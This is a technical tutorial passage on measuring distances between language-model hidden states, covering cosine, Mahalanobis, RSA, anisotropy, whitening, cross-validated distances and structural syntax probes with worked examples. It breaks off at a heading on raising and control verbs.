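$$d_E(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

$$d_M(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})^\top S^{-1} (\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})}$$

The norm $\|\mathbf{u}\|$ is the length of $\mathbf{u}$. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points. The matrix $S$ in the Mahalanobis distance is the within-class covariance. It measures how much each dimension varies among hidden states of the same class, and how the dimensions vary together.

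Suppose a two-dimensional model represents a singular noun as (10, 1) and a plural one as (13, 2). Among nouns of the same number, the first dimension has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. Then

$$\cos = \frac{130 + 2}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{173}} = 0.9986 \qquad d_E = \sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = 3.16 \qquad d_M = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{3}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{0.2}\right)^2} = 5.10$$

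The two nouns have a cosine similarity close to 1 because both vectors point mainly along the first dimension. That dimension also supplies nine tenths of the squared Euclidean distance, although two singular nouns often differ by just as much there. The nouns differ by only 1 in the second dimension, but that is five standard deviations, so it supplies 25 of the 26 units of squared Mahalanobis distance. If grammatical number is in the second dimension, only the Mahalanobis distance gives it much weight. When both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance, the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages also determines the accuracy of the best linear probe.

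### From pairs of nouns to classes

To compare all singular nouns with all plural nouns, researchers often average the hidden states of each class and measure the centroid distance, $\|\mathbf{m}_1 - \mathbf{m}_2\|$, between the two averages. This distance is hard to interpret on its own, because a distance of 5 is large if the hidden states in each class lie within 1 of their average and small if they scatter over 50. A simple correction is to divide the squared centroid distance by the trace of the within-class covariance matrix $S$, which is the sum of the within-class variances of all the dimensions.

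The silhouette score makes a similar comparison for each item. Let $a$ be a noun's average distance to the other nouns of its own class, and $b$ its average distance to the nouns of the nearest other class. The noun's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for the data set is the average over all nouns. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that items are about as far from their own class as from the other.

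Silhouettes of hidden states tend to be low because every dimension adds to both $a$ and $b$. With 512 dimensions, a within-class variance of 1 in each, and class centroids 4 apart, the average squared distance is 1,024 between two nouns of the same class and 1,040 between nouns of different classes. So $a$ is about 32.0 and $b$ is about 32.2, which gives a silhouette of about 0.008, even though the centroids are four standard deviations apart along the line that joins them.

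Some published distances are probe results. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) lists the accuracy of a linear decoder among the popular ways to measure distances between representations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used logistic regression this way in its main analysis, treating two emotions as far apart if the classifier separated them well. A second analysis instead used the cosine distance between the average hidden states of each emotion, and it supported the main findings. However, it was not a fully independent check, because the averages included only correctly classified examples, and the excluded ones probably lay closer to other emotions.

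### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

RSA starts with a chosen set of items and keeps the distance between every pair, instead of reducing each class to an average. Suppose a model represents four nouns in two dimensions, with "dog" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (0, 3), "table" at (4, 0) and "tables" at (4, 3). The first dimension encodes the noun and the second encodes its number, both without error.

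The second step is to measure the Euclidean distance between every pair. The third is to write down the distances the hypothesis predicts, again 0 for pairs of nouns with the same grammatical number and 1 for all other pairs.

| Pair | Measured distance | Predicted by number |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dogs | 3 | 1 |
| table, tables | 3 | 1 |
| dog, table | 4 | 0 |
| dogs, tables | 4 | 0 |
| dog, tables | 5 | 1 |
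| dogs, table | 5 | 1 |

The fourth step is to correlate the two columns. The measured distances average 4 both for pairs with the same number and for pairs with different numbers, so the correlation is zero, although the model encodes number perfectly. This happens because the two pairs that share a dictionary word are close together despite differing in number. Without them, the remaining four pairs give a correlation of 1. Such pairs matter less in a larger sample. With 20 words in both forms, they are only 20 of the 780 pairs.

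The right correlation depends on what the hypothesis predicts. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) recommend a rank correlation if the hypothesis predicts only which distances are larger, and Pearson's correlation if the sizes of the differences matter too. Among rank correlations, they prefer Kendall's tau-a when a hypothesis predicts the same distance for many pairs, as the number hypothesis does. Tau-a is computed by checking, for every two distances in the table, whether the hypothesis puts them in the right order. Tied predictions add nothing to the score, and a hypothesis that contains only zeros and ones produces many of them. With 20 singular and 20 plural nouns, the highest possible tau-a is 0.50.

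The last step is a permutation test like the one for probes, except that after each shuffle of the nouns' labels the researcher recalculates the predicted distances instead of refitting a probe. Shuffling the 780 predicted distances individually would be wrong because they are not independent. Each of the 40 nouns appears in 39 pairs, so one unusual noun changes 39 distances. Treating the pairs as independent makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. The number of nouns also limits how small the p-value can be. For example, eight nouns can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03.

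Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used RSA to study how the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, change during training. They analysed 153 saved versions of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They measured distances between embeddings with Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values in each vector with their ranks, and used Kendall's tau to compare these distances with those predicted under each hypothesis. For the part-of-speech hypothesis, the predicted distance was 0 if two words had the same part of speech and 1 otherwise.

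In Pythia, the correlations with part of speech and verb classes peaked after about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech rose steeply at a similar point but then kept rising. Papadimitriou and Prince caution against giving the absolute values much weight, since no single grammatical category could explain most of the distances in a vocabulary. They also built a random hypothesis whose groups matched the verb classes in number and size but contained randomly drawn words. This is like a single shuffle in a permutation test, and repeating it many times would show how much the score varies by chance.

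After the early peak, the pairs of words that moved closest together in Pythia were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest this is a side effect of the model learning the words' meanings, since the two forms mean nearly the same thing. In an RSA for grammatical number, the change would count against the hypothesis because it brings singular and plural nouns closer together, as with "dog" and "dogs" in the table.

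RSA can also compare two sets of hidden states. In *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues correlated the table of cosine similarities from a model's first layer with the table from its last. The correlation was about 0.75 to 0.80 for two recurrent models with two layers each, and about 0.35 for BERT, which has twelve.

### A shared direction

Zero is a natural baseline for the cosine similarity of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are usually almost at right angles, but not for that of hidden states. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. It was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and then rose to almost 1 in the last. The hidden states occupy a narrow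 cone, a property known as anisotropy.

A large average vector is enough to produce this. Write each hidden state as the average $\mathbf{m}$ of all hidden states plus a deviation, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the deviations. For two unrelated words, the deviations cancel out on average in the dot product but still add to the length of each vector, so

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

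An average cosine of 0.99 therefore means that everything that distinguishes one hidden state from another accounts for about 1% of their squared length.

A raw cosine can't be interpreted without this baseline. If two uses of the same word have a cosine of 0.95 and random words in that layer average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 seems high. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average cosine between random words from the raw cosine.

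Current models are at least as anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models in five families. At the layers where the models' languages overlapped most, random hidden states had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99, with Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B at the top of the range. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports baselines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for three models of program code, even at the layer where each model's baseline was lowest. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports baselines above 0.90 for several Qwen models. That study also normalises similarity by subtracting the baseline and dividing by 1 minus the baseline. Without the division, identical vectors would score only 0.01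 when the baseline is 0.99; with it, they score 1.

### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that very few dimensions are responsible for most of the anisotropy. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

so they could work out how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine of random words. In the tenth and eleventh layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019 with 768 dimensions, a single dimension contributed over 99%. In the last layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

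A dimension with a large but constant value raises all cosines by a similar amount and barely changes their order. A dimension that also varies a lot can determine which pairs seem most similar. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones after one dimension was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one dimension was removed and 23% after three were. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

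The dominant dimensions responded mostly to full stops and to the first token of the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the words GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, but it had a larger effect on BERT's predictions. Comparisons of raw cosines in the later layers of these models may therefore depend mainly on punctuation and position. The input layer was much less affected, and cosines with five dimensions removed still explained over 99% of the variance there in three of the four models. This fits with the results of Papadimitriou and Prince, who repeated their tests of word meaning on vocabulary vectors with Euclidean and cosine distance and got nearly the same results as with ranks.

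Newer models differ widely in this respect. Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A few directions accounted for over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of the Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models, but the variance was not concentrated this way in Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2.

A high average cosine does not show whether a model's hidden states vary along many directions or only a few. Holmström and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state and counted the directions needed to cover 98% of the variance. Random hidden states had an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but covering the variance took 3,477 directions in OPT and two in Qwen3. Distances in Qwen3 therefore depend almost entirely on two directions. At the layers where this happened, a linear probe restricted to those two directions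 could not identify a token's language, but a probe on the remaining 2% of the variance identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy.

Dominant dimensions also complicate the interpretation of weak RSA results. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how 12 models arrange emotions, using a table of cosine distances between emotions for each model. The table from the base version of Gemma 3 1B, which is highly anisotropic, correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other models' tables. The study attributes this to numerical noise, which would make Gemma's table unreliable. But a table dominated by one or two large dimensions would also correlate poorly with the others, even if it were reproducible. Recomputing it on a second set of sentences would help distinguish between these explanations.

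### Norms that grow with depth

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so hidden states tend to get longer as they pass through the model. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared length after $L$ layers is $L$ on average, so the length is about $\sqrt{L}$. A later layer must add a vector of about that length to have an effect comparable to an earlier layer's, so hidden states grow even faster.

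*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers as common. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), which covers a limited range of layers, reports smaller growth, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

Raw Euclidean distances cannot be compared across layers, because they grow with the length of the vectors. Suppose the centroids of singular and plural nouns are 10 apart at an early layer of a model and 44 apart at a late one. The model may separate them more clearly at the late layer, or every vector may simply be 4.4 times as long. A uniform increase in length makes little difference to the model's computation, because each block in a standard current architecture rescales its input to a fixed size before using it. Cosine similarity, Mahalanobis distance, silhouettes and RSA correlations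 do not change when every vector grows by the same factor.

Within a single layer, norms cause less trouble. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that hidden states had very similar norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If two vectors both have norm $r$, then

$$d_E^2 = 2r^2\,(1 - \cos)$$

so Euclidean and cosine distance put pairs in the same order. The rule breaks down for tokens with unusually long vectors.

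### Centring, standardising and whitening

Three treatments of the hidden states correct for these distortions. Centring subtracts the average hidden state from each one. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Whitening does both and removes the correlations between dimensions. The table shows the results for the two nouns at (10, 1) and (13, 2), assuming that the average of all nouns is (11, 1.5) and using the within-class standard deviations of 3 and 0.2.

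| Treatment | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 3.16 |
| Centring | −0.98 | 3.16 |
| Standardising | −0.99 | 5.10 |
| Whitening, if the two dimensions correlate at 0.8 | −0.99 | 7.07 |

Centring can make two vectors that point in almost the same direction point in almost opposite ones, but it does not change the Euclidean distance between them, because it subtracts the same vector from both. Centring often changes cosine values more than their ranking. Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's nearest neighbours by cosine belong to other languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average.

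Centring also cannot help if a few dimensions vary much more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the treatments by comparing cosines between words with people's judgements of how similar the words are. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, whose dominant dimensions vary the most. Standardising worked best overall and improved almost every layer. Replacing values with ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less, and it needs no averages from a larger corpus.

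Researchers usually standardise each dimension by its standard deviation across all items, which includes the gap between the classes. If the singular and plural centroids in the example differ by 1 in the second dimension, and the classes are equally large, the overall standard deviation there is 0.54, compared with 0.2 within each class. The gap then counts as 1.9 standard deviations instead of 5. Standardising by the overall standard deviation therefore reduces the influence of the dimensions that separate the classes best.

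Whitening with the within-class covariance turns the Euclidean distance into the Mahalanobis distance. In the last row of the table, the two nouns differ by one standard deviation in the first dimension and five in the second. If the dimensions usually rise and fall together, this mismatch is more unusual than if they were uncorrelated, and the distance increases from 5.10 to 7.07.

The covariance matrix $S$ is hard to estimate. With 2,048 dimensions, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Forty nouns in two classes vary around their class means in at most 38 directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. Even with several thousand nouns, whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, where the estimates are poorest. The usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix. If that matrix contains only the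 variances, more shrinkage makes whitening more like standardising each dimension.

### Why centroid distances come out too large

None of these treatments corrects the error that comes from averaging a limited number of items. The centroid of 20 plural nouns differs a little from the average of all plurals, and the centroid of 20 singulars has its own error. In thousands of dimensions, the two errors almost never cancel, so they make the centroids farther apart than the full averages are.

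If the classes have true averages $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_2$, the same covariance $S$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent items, the sample centroids have covariances $S/n_1$ and $S/n_2$. Their expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{m}_1 - \mathbf{m}_2\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_2\|^2 + \text{tr}(S)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With 20 items per class, the second term is $0.1\,\text{tr}(S)$, even if the classes do not differ. In 2,048 dimensions with a variance of 1 each, that is 204.8, so the centroids of two identical classes should be about 14 apart. A real difference of four standard deviations along one direction adds only 16 to the squared distance.

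The bias depends on sample size, so rare classes look further apart than common ones. The bias is $0.2\,\text{tr}(S)$ for two classes of 10 items and $0.02\,\text{tr}(S)$ for two classes of 100. It also grows with the norms of the hidden states. If all hidden states become 4.4 times as long, the bias in the squared distance becomes 19 times as large. A permutation test on the centroid distance is still valid, because every shuffle keeps the class sizes and so has a similar bias, but the distance itself overstates how different the classes are.

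In RSA, a bias that is equal for all pairs does not affect Pearson's correlation, but one that differs between pairs does. Diedrichsen and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated measurements of four conditions that consisted only of noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between the noise in neighbouring conditions. A hypothesis that grouped conditions 1 and 2 should have fit no better than one that grouped 1 and 3. The first fit better in about 77% of the simulations with ordinary distances, and in half of them with unbiased distances.

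In brain scans, measuring the same stimulus twice gives different results, and this noise biases the distances used in representational similarity analysis (RSA). A language model in normal use computes the same hidden states every time it processes the same sentence, so RSA on the hidden states of individual tokens has no measurement noise to correct. The bias does appear when researchers average over a sample of words or sentences and want to generalize to the rest.

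Cross-validation removes it. The researcher splits the items of each class into two independent halves, A and B, calculates the difference between the centroids in each half, and takes the dot product:

$$\hat{d}^{\,2}_{CV} = (\mathbf{m}_1^A - \mathbf{m}_2^A)\cdot(\mathbf{m}_1^B - \mathbf{m}_2^B)$$

A cross-validated distance estimates the difference between two classes separately in each half of the data, then takes the dot product of the two estimates. A real difference points in the same direction in both halves and contributes its full squared length. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product is zero on average. If the classes do not differ, the result is as likely to be slightly negative as slightly positive. Because it can be negative, it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*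 (2024) notes. Its advantage is that an average of zero indicates no difference between the classes. If the researcher whitens the data first, the result is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived its mean and covariance, which make it possible to test whether two such distances differ.

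Splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. With $M$ equal parts, the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise is $M/(M-1)$ times that of the ordinary distance, so it doubles with two parts and increases by a quarter with five.

One can also reduce the bias without splitting the data. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the cross-validated squared distance equals the average distance between classes minus the average distance within them. This difference can also be calculated from all pairs of items. For squared Euclidean distance, this amounts to estimating the bias term from the data and subtracting it. In their simulations, the version without a split was sometimes slightly more accurate. For distances based on correlation, however, neither method removes the bias completely, and it is better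 to average the items in each part of the split data before correlating them.

Cross-validation works only if the two halves are independent. Sentences from the same document share a topic and a style, so they should go in the same half. If the same nouns appear in both halves, their peculiarities are included in the dot product as part of the difference between singular and plural. To estimate the distance for nouns in general, the researcher has to put different nouns in each half.

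## The structural probe, a distance that is itself trained

The Mahalanobis distance weights the directions of a hidden state by how much items of the same class scatter along them. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) instead learned the weights from examples. They looked for a distance that would reproduce a sentence's syntax tree, to test whether hidden states contain the whole tree.

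### From a tree to a distance

Hewitt and Manning used dependency trees, which link each word except the root to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase the cats", the root is "chase". "Dogs" and "cats" depend on it as its subject and object, and "the" depends on "cats". The tree distance between two words is the number of links, or edges, on the path between them, so "Dogs" and "the" are three edges apart.

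The probe is a matrix $B$ that turns a hidden state with $m$ dimensions into a vector with $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is at most $m$. The distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared length of their difference after this transformation:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \|B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\|^2 = (\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)^\top B^\top B\,(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same form, with $S^{-1}$ in place of $B^\top B$. Training adjusts $B$ to bring these distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in a corpus of sentences with known trees:

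$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 \right|$$

A sentence $s$ with $|s|$ words has $|s|^2$ ordered pairs of words, so dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating the loss. The loss includes every pair, not only the pairs that share an edge in the parse tree.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and a possible reason is geometric. Suppose a word has three neighbours in the tree, each one edge from it and two edges from each other. With ordinary distances, any two of the neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances avoid this problem. If every edge has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of edges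 between them.

To recover a tree from the distances, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The first score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the share of the true tree's links that appear in this tree, ignoring punctuation. For the second score, Hewitt and Manning computed the Spearman correlation between each word's predicted and true distances to the other words in its sentence. They averaged the results over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

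### A four-word example

Suppose a model has hidden states with four dimensions and represents "Dogs" as (1, 0, 0, 0), "chase" as (0, 0, 0, 4), "the" as (0, 1, 1, 8) and "cats" as (0, 1, 0, 1). The first three dimensions encode the tree, and the fourth encodes something unrelated, such as part of speech. The table compares the raw squared distances with those from two possible probes, one that multiplies the fourth dimension by 0.2 and one that removes it.

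| Pair | Edges in the tree | Raw | Fourth dimension × 0.2 | Fourth dimension removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 17 | 1.64 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 10 | 1.36 | 1 |
| the, cats | 1 | 50 | 2.96 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 3 | 2.04 | 2 |
| chase, the | 2 | 18 | 2.64 | 2 |
| dogs, the | 3 | 67 | 5.56 | 3 |
| **Loss** | | 19.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| **Correct edges** | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
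| **Rank correlation** | | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1 |

With the raw distances, the spanning tree first links "dogs" to "cats" (3) and then "cats" to "chase" (10). The next shortest link, from "dogs" to "chase" (17), would close a loop, so the last link goes from "chase" to "the" (18). Only the link between "cats" and "chase" is right. Shrinking the fourth dimension correctly links the subject, "dogs", to "chase", but "the" is still slightly closer to "chase" than to "cats". Removing the dimension gives the exact tree.

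Four words can form 16 different trees, and a random one contains half of the true edges on average. A random tree over $n$ words contains any given edge with probability $2/n$, so a high UUAS is more impressive for long sentences than for short ones.

A good fit to a single sentence would also mean little. If four hidden states are in general position, some matrix $B$ can map them to any four points and so produce any of the 16 trees. The researcher therefore has to fit one matrix to thousands of sentences and score it on others.

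### Both a probe and a distance

All three distance columns come from the same hidden states. A researcher who measured only raw distances would conclude that this model groups "dogs" with "cats" and largely ignores syntax, but would find a perfect tree with a structural probe. Both findings would be right, because the raw distances depend on all four dimensions and the trained distances depend on three.

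The structural probe resembles RSA, except that it fits $B$ to the trees before comparing distances. With 768 input dimensions and 64 output dimensions, $B$ has 49,152 trainable parameters. Success on new sentences shows that distances along some directions in the hidden states follow the tree, but those directions may contribute little to the raw distances.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) compared trees built from the raw distances at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large with trees from trained probes. The probes recovered far more of the true edges overall. Raw distances did as well only in special cases, such as subjects right next to their verbs and edges ten levels down in the tree, where the probes had become inaccurate.

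The probe also needs few directions. Hewitt and Manning varied $k$ and found no gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024. This result supports the claim that a small part of the space is enough to read the tree. Hewitt and Manning also suggest that the model uses this part to encode syntax, but they did not test whether it does.

### BERT and ELMo against the baselines

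Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, whose sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*. They compared BERT and ELMo with four baselines. The first links each word to the next. The second uses ELMo's input layer, which has no information about context or position. The third replaces each word's input vector with an average over the whole sentence, in which the weights halve with each step away from that word. The fourth passes the input vectors through a recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's, but with random weights.

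| Representation | UUAS (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, weighted average of input layer | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| ELMo, random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

Linking each word to the next recovers nearly half of the edges, because English words often depend on the word beside them. The random layer adds 11 points, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees mostly depart from this chain in simple ways. Training ELMo's first layer adds 17 points over the random layer, which is the table's best estimate of what training contributed to the tree. The table has no such estimate for BERT, because the random layer has ELMo's architecture and receives ELMo's trained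 input vectors.

A second version of the probe uses the squared length of $B\mathbf{h}$ to predict each word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the root. Depth gives the edges a direction, because the deeper of two linked words depends on the other. The word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90.1% of sentences for layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the random layer and 54.3% for ELMo's input layer.

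Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a network with more layers could parse more accurately from the same hidden states. They chose a restrictive probe to test whether a single linear transformation makes all pairwise distances in a sentence match the tree.

Newer and larger models do not score higher. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes with 64 output dimensions on five models, also on the Penn Treebank. BERT-base reached a best UUAS of 81.5%, compared with 78.3% for GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, and 76.2% for the newer ModernBERT-base.

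They also probed a version of the RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. It reached only 9.3%, about what random trees would score on 22-word sentences. This is strong evidence that the probe cannot produce trees without information from the representation. The whole drop is harder to attribute to word order, because ELMo's input vectors have no information about order either and still reached 26.8% in Hewitt and Manning's experiment.

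### Sentences made of pseudowords

A probe could find many edges without any syntax in the usual sense. The words "dogs", "chase" and "cats" suggest who chases whom even in the wrong order, because dogs typically chase cats. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences such as Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Maudslay and Cotterell tested structural probes on sentences of this kind in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021).

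Maudslay and Cotterell took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, such as plural noun or present participle. They left the syntax trees and function words such as "the" unchanged. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences, then compared the probes' scores on the original and altered test sentences.

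They tested two probes on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored the structural probe only by rank correlation. The other, which they call the perceptron probe, also computes distances from a learned matrix, but it is trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree, so they scored it by UUAS. Its UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average across the three models. For BERT, it still beat the best baseline, static word vectors combined with position information, by 20.4 points.

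The structural probe's scores fell closer to the baselines. One baseline ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

The probes therefore depend partly on the content words, and their scores on ordinary text overstate how much syntax they detect independently of meaning. The drop may not come entirely from the loss of meaning, because pseudowords are also new to the model and their hidden states may differ from anything in the probe's training data. Maudslay and Cotterell say the fault may lie with the probes rather than the models. They wanted to train the probes on pseudowords too, but did not have enough of them.

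When a model split a word into several tokens, the probe used the hidden state of the first, which may have hurt GPT-2's results in particular. Endings such as "-s" and "-ing" are among the few grammatical cues that pseudowords keep. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the hidden state of a pseudoword's first token has no information about an ending in a later token. BERT and RoBERTa attend in both directions, so the first token's hidden state can include that information.

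The drop also occurs in other languages and with a different type of dependency probe. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) created grammatical nonsense sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. The probe did worse on these than on the original sentences, both for models that predict the next word and for models that fill in blanks.

### Long links and interfering nouns

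An average score does not show which edges a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón and colleagues examined three factors that might affect whether a probe recovers an edge: the linear distance between the two words, the depth of the edge in the tree, and surprisal. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so unexpected words have high surprisal. They used an English treebank and 80,000 artificial sentences that varied these factors separately. They tested the structural probe and an extension, the polar probe, which is also trained so that the direction between two linked words indicates their relation, such as subject or object.

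Linear distance and depth both lowered accuracy, while surprisal had little effect. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words reduced the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb edge by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance.

Depth and linear distance usually increase together, but in nested clauses the deepest subject and verb can also be the closest, as "fox" and "protects" are in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". In such sentences, accuracy was higher for the inner pairs than for the outer ones, so distance mattered more than depth. In sentences such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", where every subject is equally close to its verb, accuracy tended to fall with depth,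 though it recovered somewhat for the last clause.

The polar probe failed most clearly on sentences where a single prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb belongs with "keys", but "cabinet" is nearer in word order. The probe often linked the verb to both nouns in such sentences, and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. Hewitt and Manning had offered the same construction as a reason to care about tree distance. They argued that if the verb is closer to its subject than to any other noun, that would explain how a model chooses "are" despite the singular "cabinet". The polar probe's distances often do not have this property, so they cannot be the explanation in those cases. Whether probe scores predict a model's grammatical behaviour at all is a separate empirical question.

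The polar probe made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, plausibly because its distances partly reflect agreement. When only one noun matches the verb in number, the match helps to identify the subject. Ungrammatical verb forms, which remove this cue, also increased errors.

The pseudoword results cast doubt on Diego-Simón and colleagues' view that the weak effect of surprisal suggests probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep links. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context, but even an unexpected word in ordinary text has a familiar meaning, which a pseudoword lacks. A probe could therefore be insensitive to surprisal and still depend on meaning.

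They list several possible causes of the errors. Most edges in the training data link neighbouring words, which could bias the probe towards short links. The model might encode syntax in a curved part of the space that no matrix can flatten, or it might not encode the tree fully. These causes would need different remedies, and a low score does not show which one is responsible.

Vigneaux and colleagues confirmed the effect of linear distance and broke accuracy down by grammatical relation. Accuracy was highest for fixed expressions such as "up to" and for passive auxiliaries. It was lowest for adverbial clauses, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", where the edge connects "burned" and "forgot". Adverbial clauses make up less than 1% of the edges in the treebank, so a probe could miss all of them and lose less than one point of UUAS.

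Vigneaux and colleagues predicted 74% of the variation in BERT-base's accuracy across 42 relations from the average and spread of the linear distance, on a logarithmic scale, and how varied in meaning the relation's head words are. The head is the word that the other depends on. Relations with more varied heads had lower accuracy, while the variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect. They take this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, since a fully abstract subject relation would look the same for every verb. As with the pseudoword test, the result could also reflect what the probe learned, because its matrix has to fit more kinds of word pair when the heads vary more.

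### Raising and control verbs

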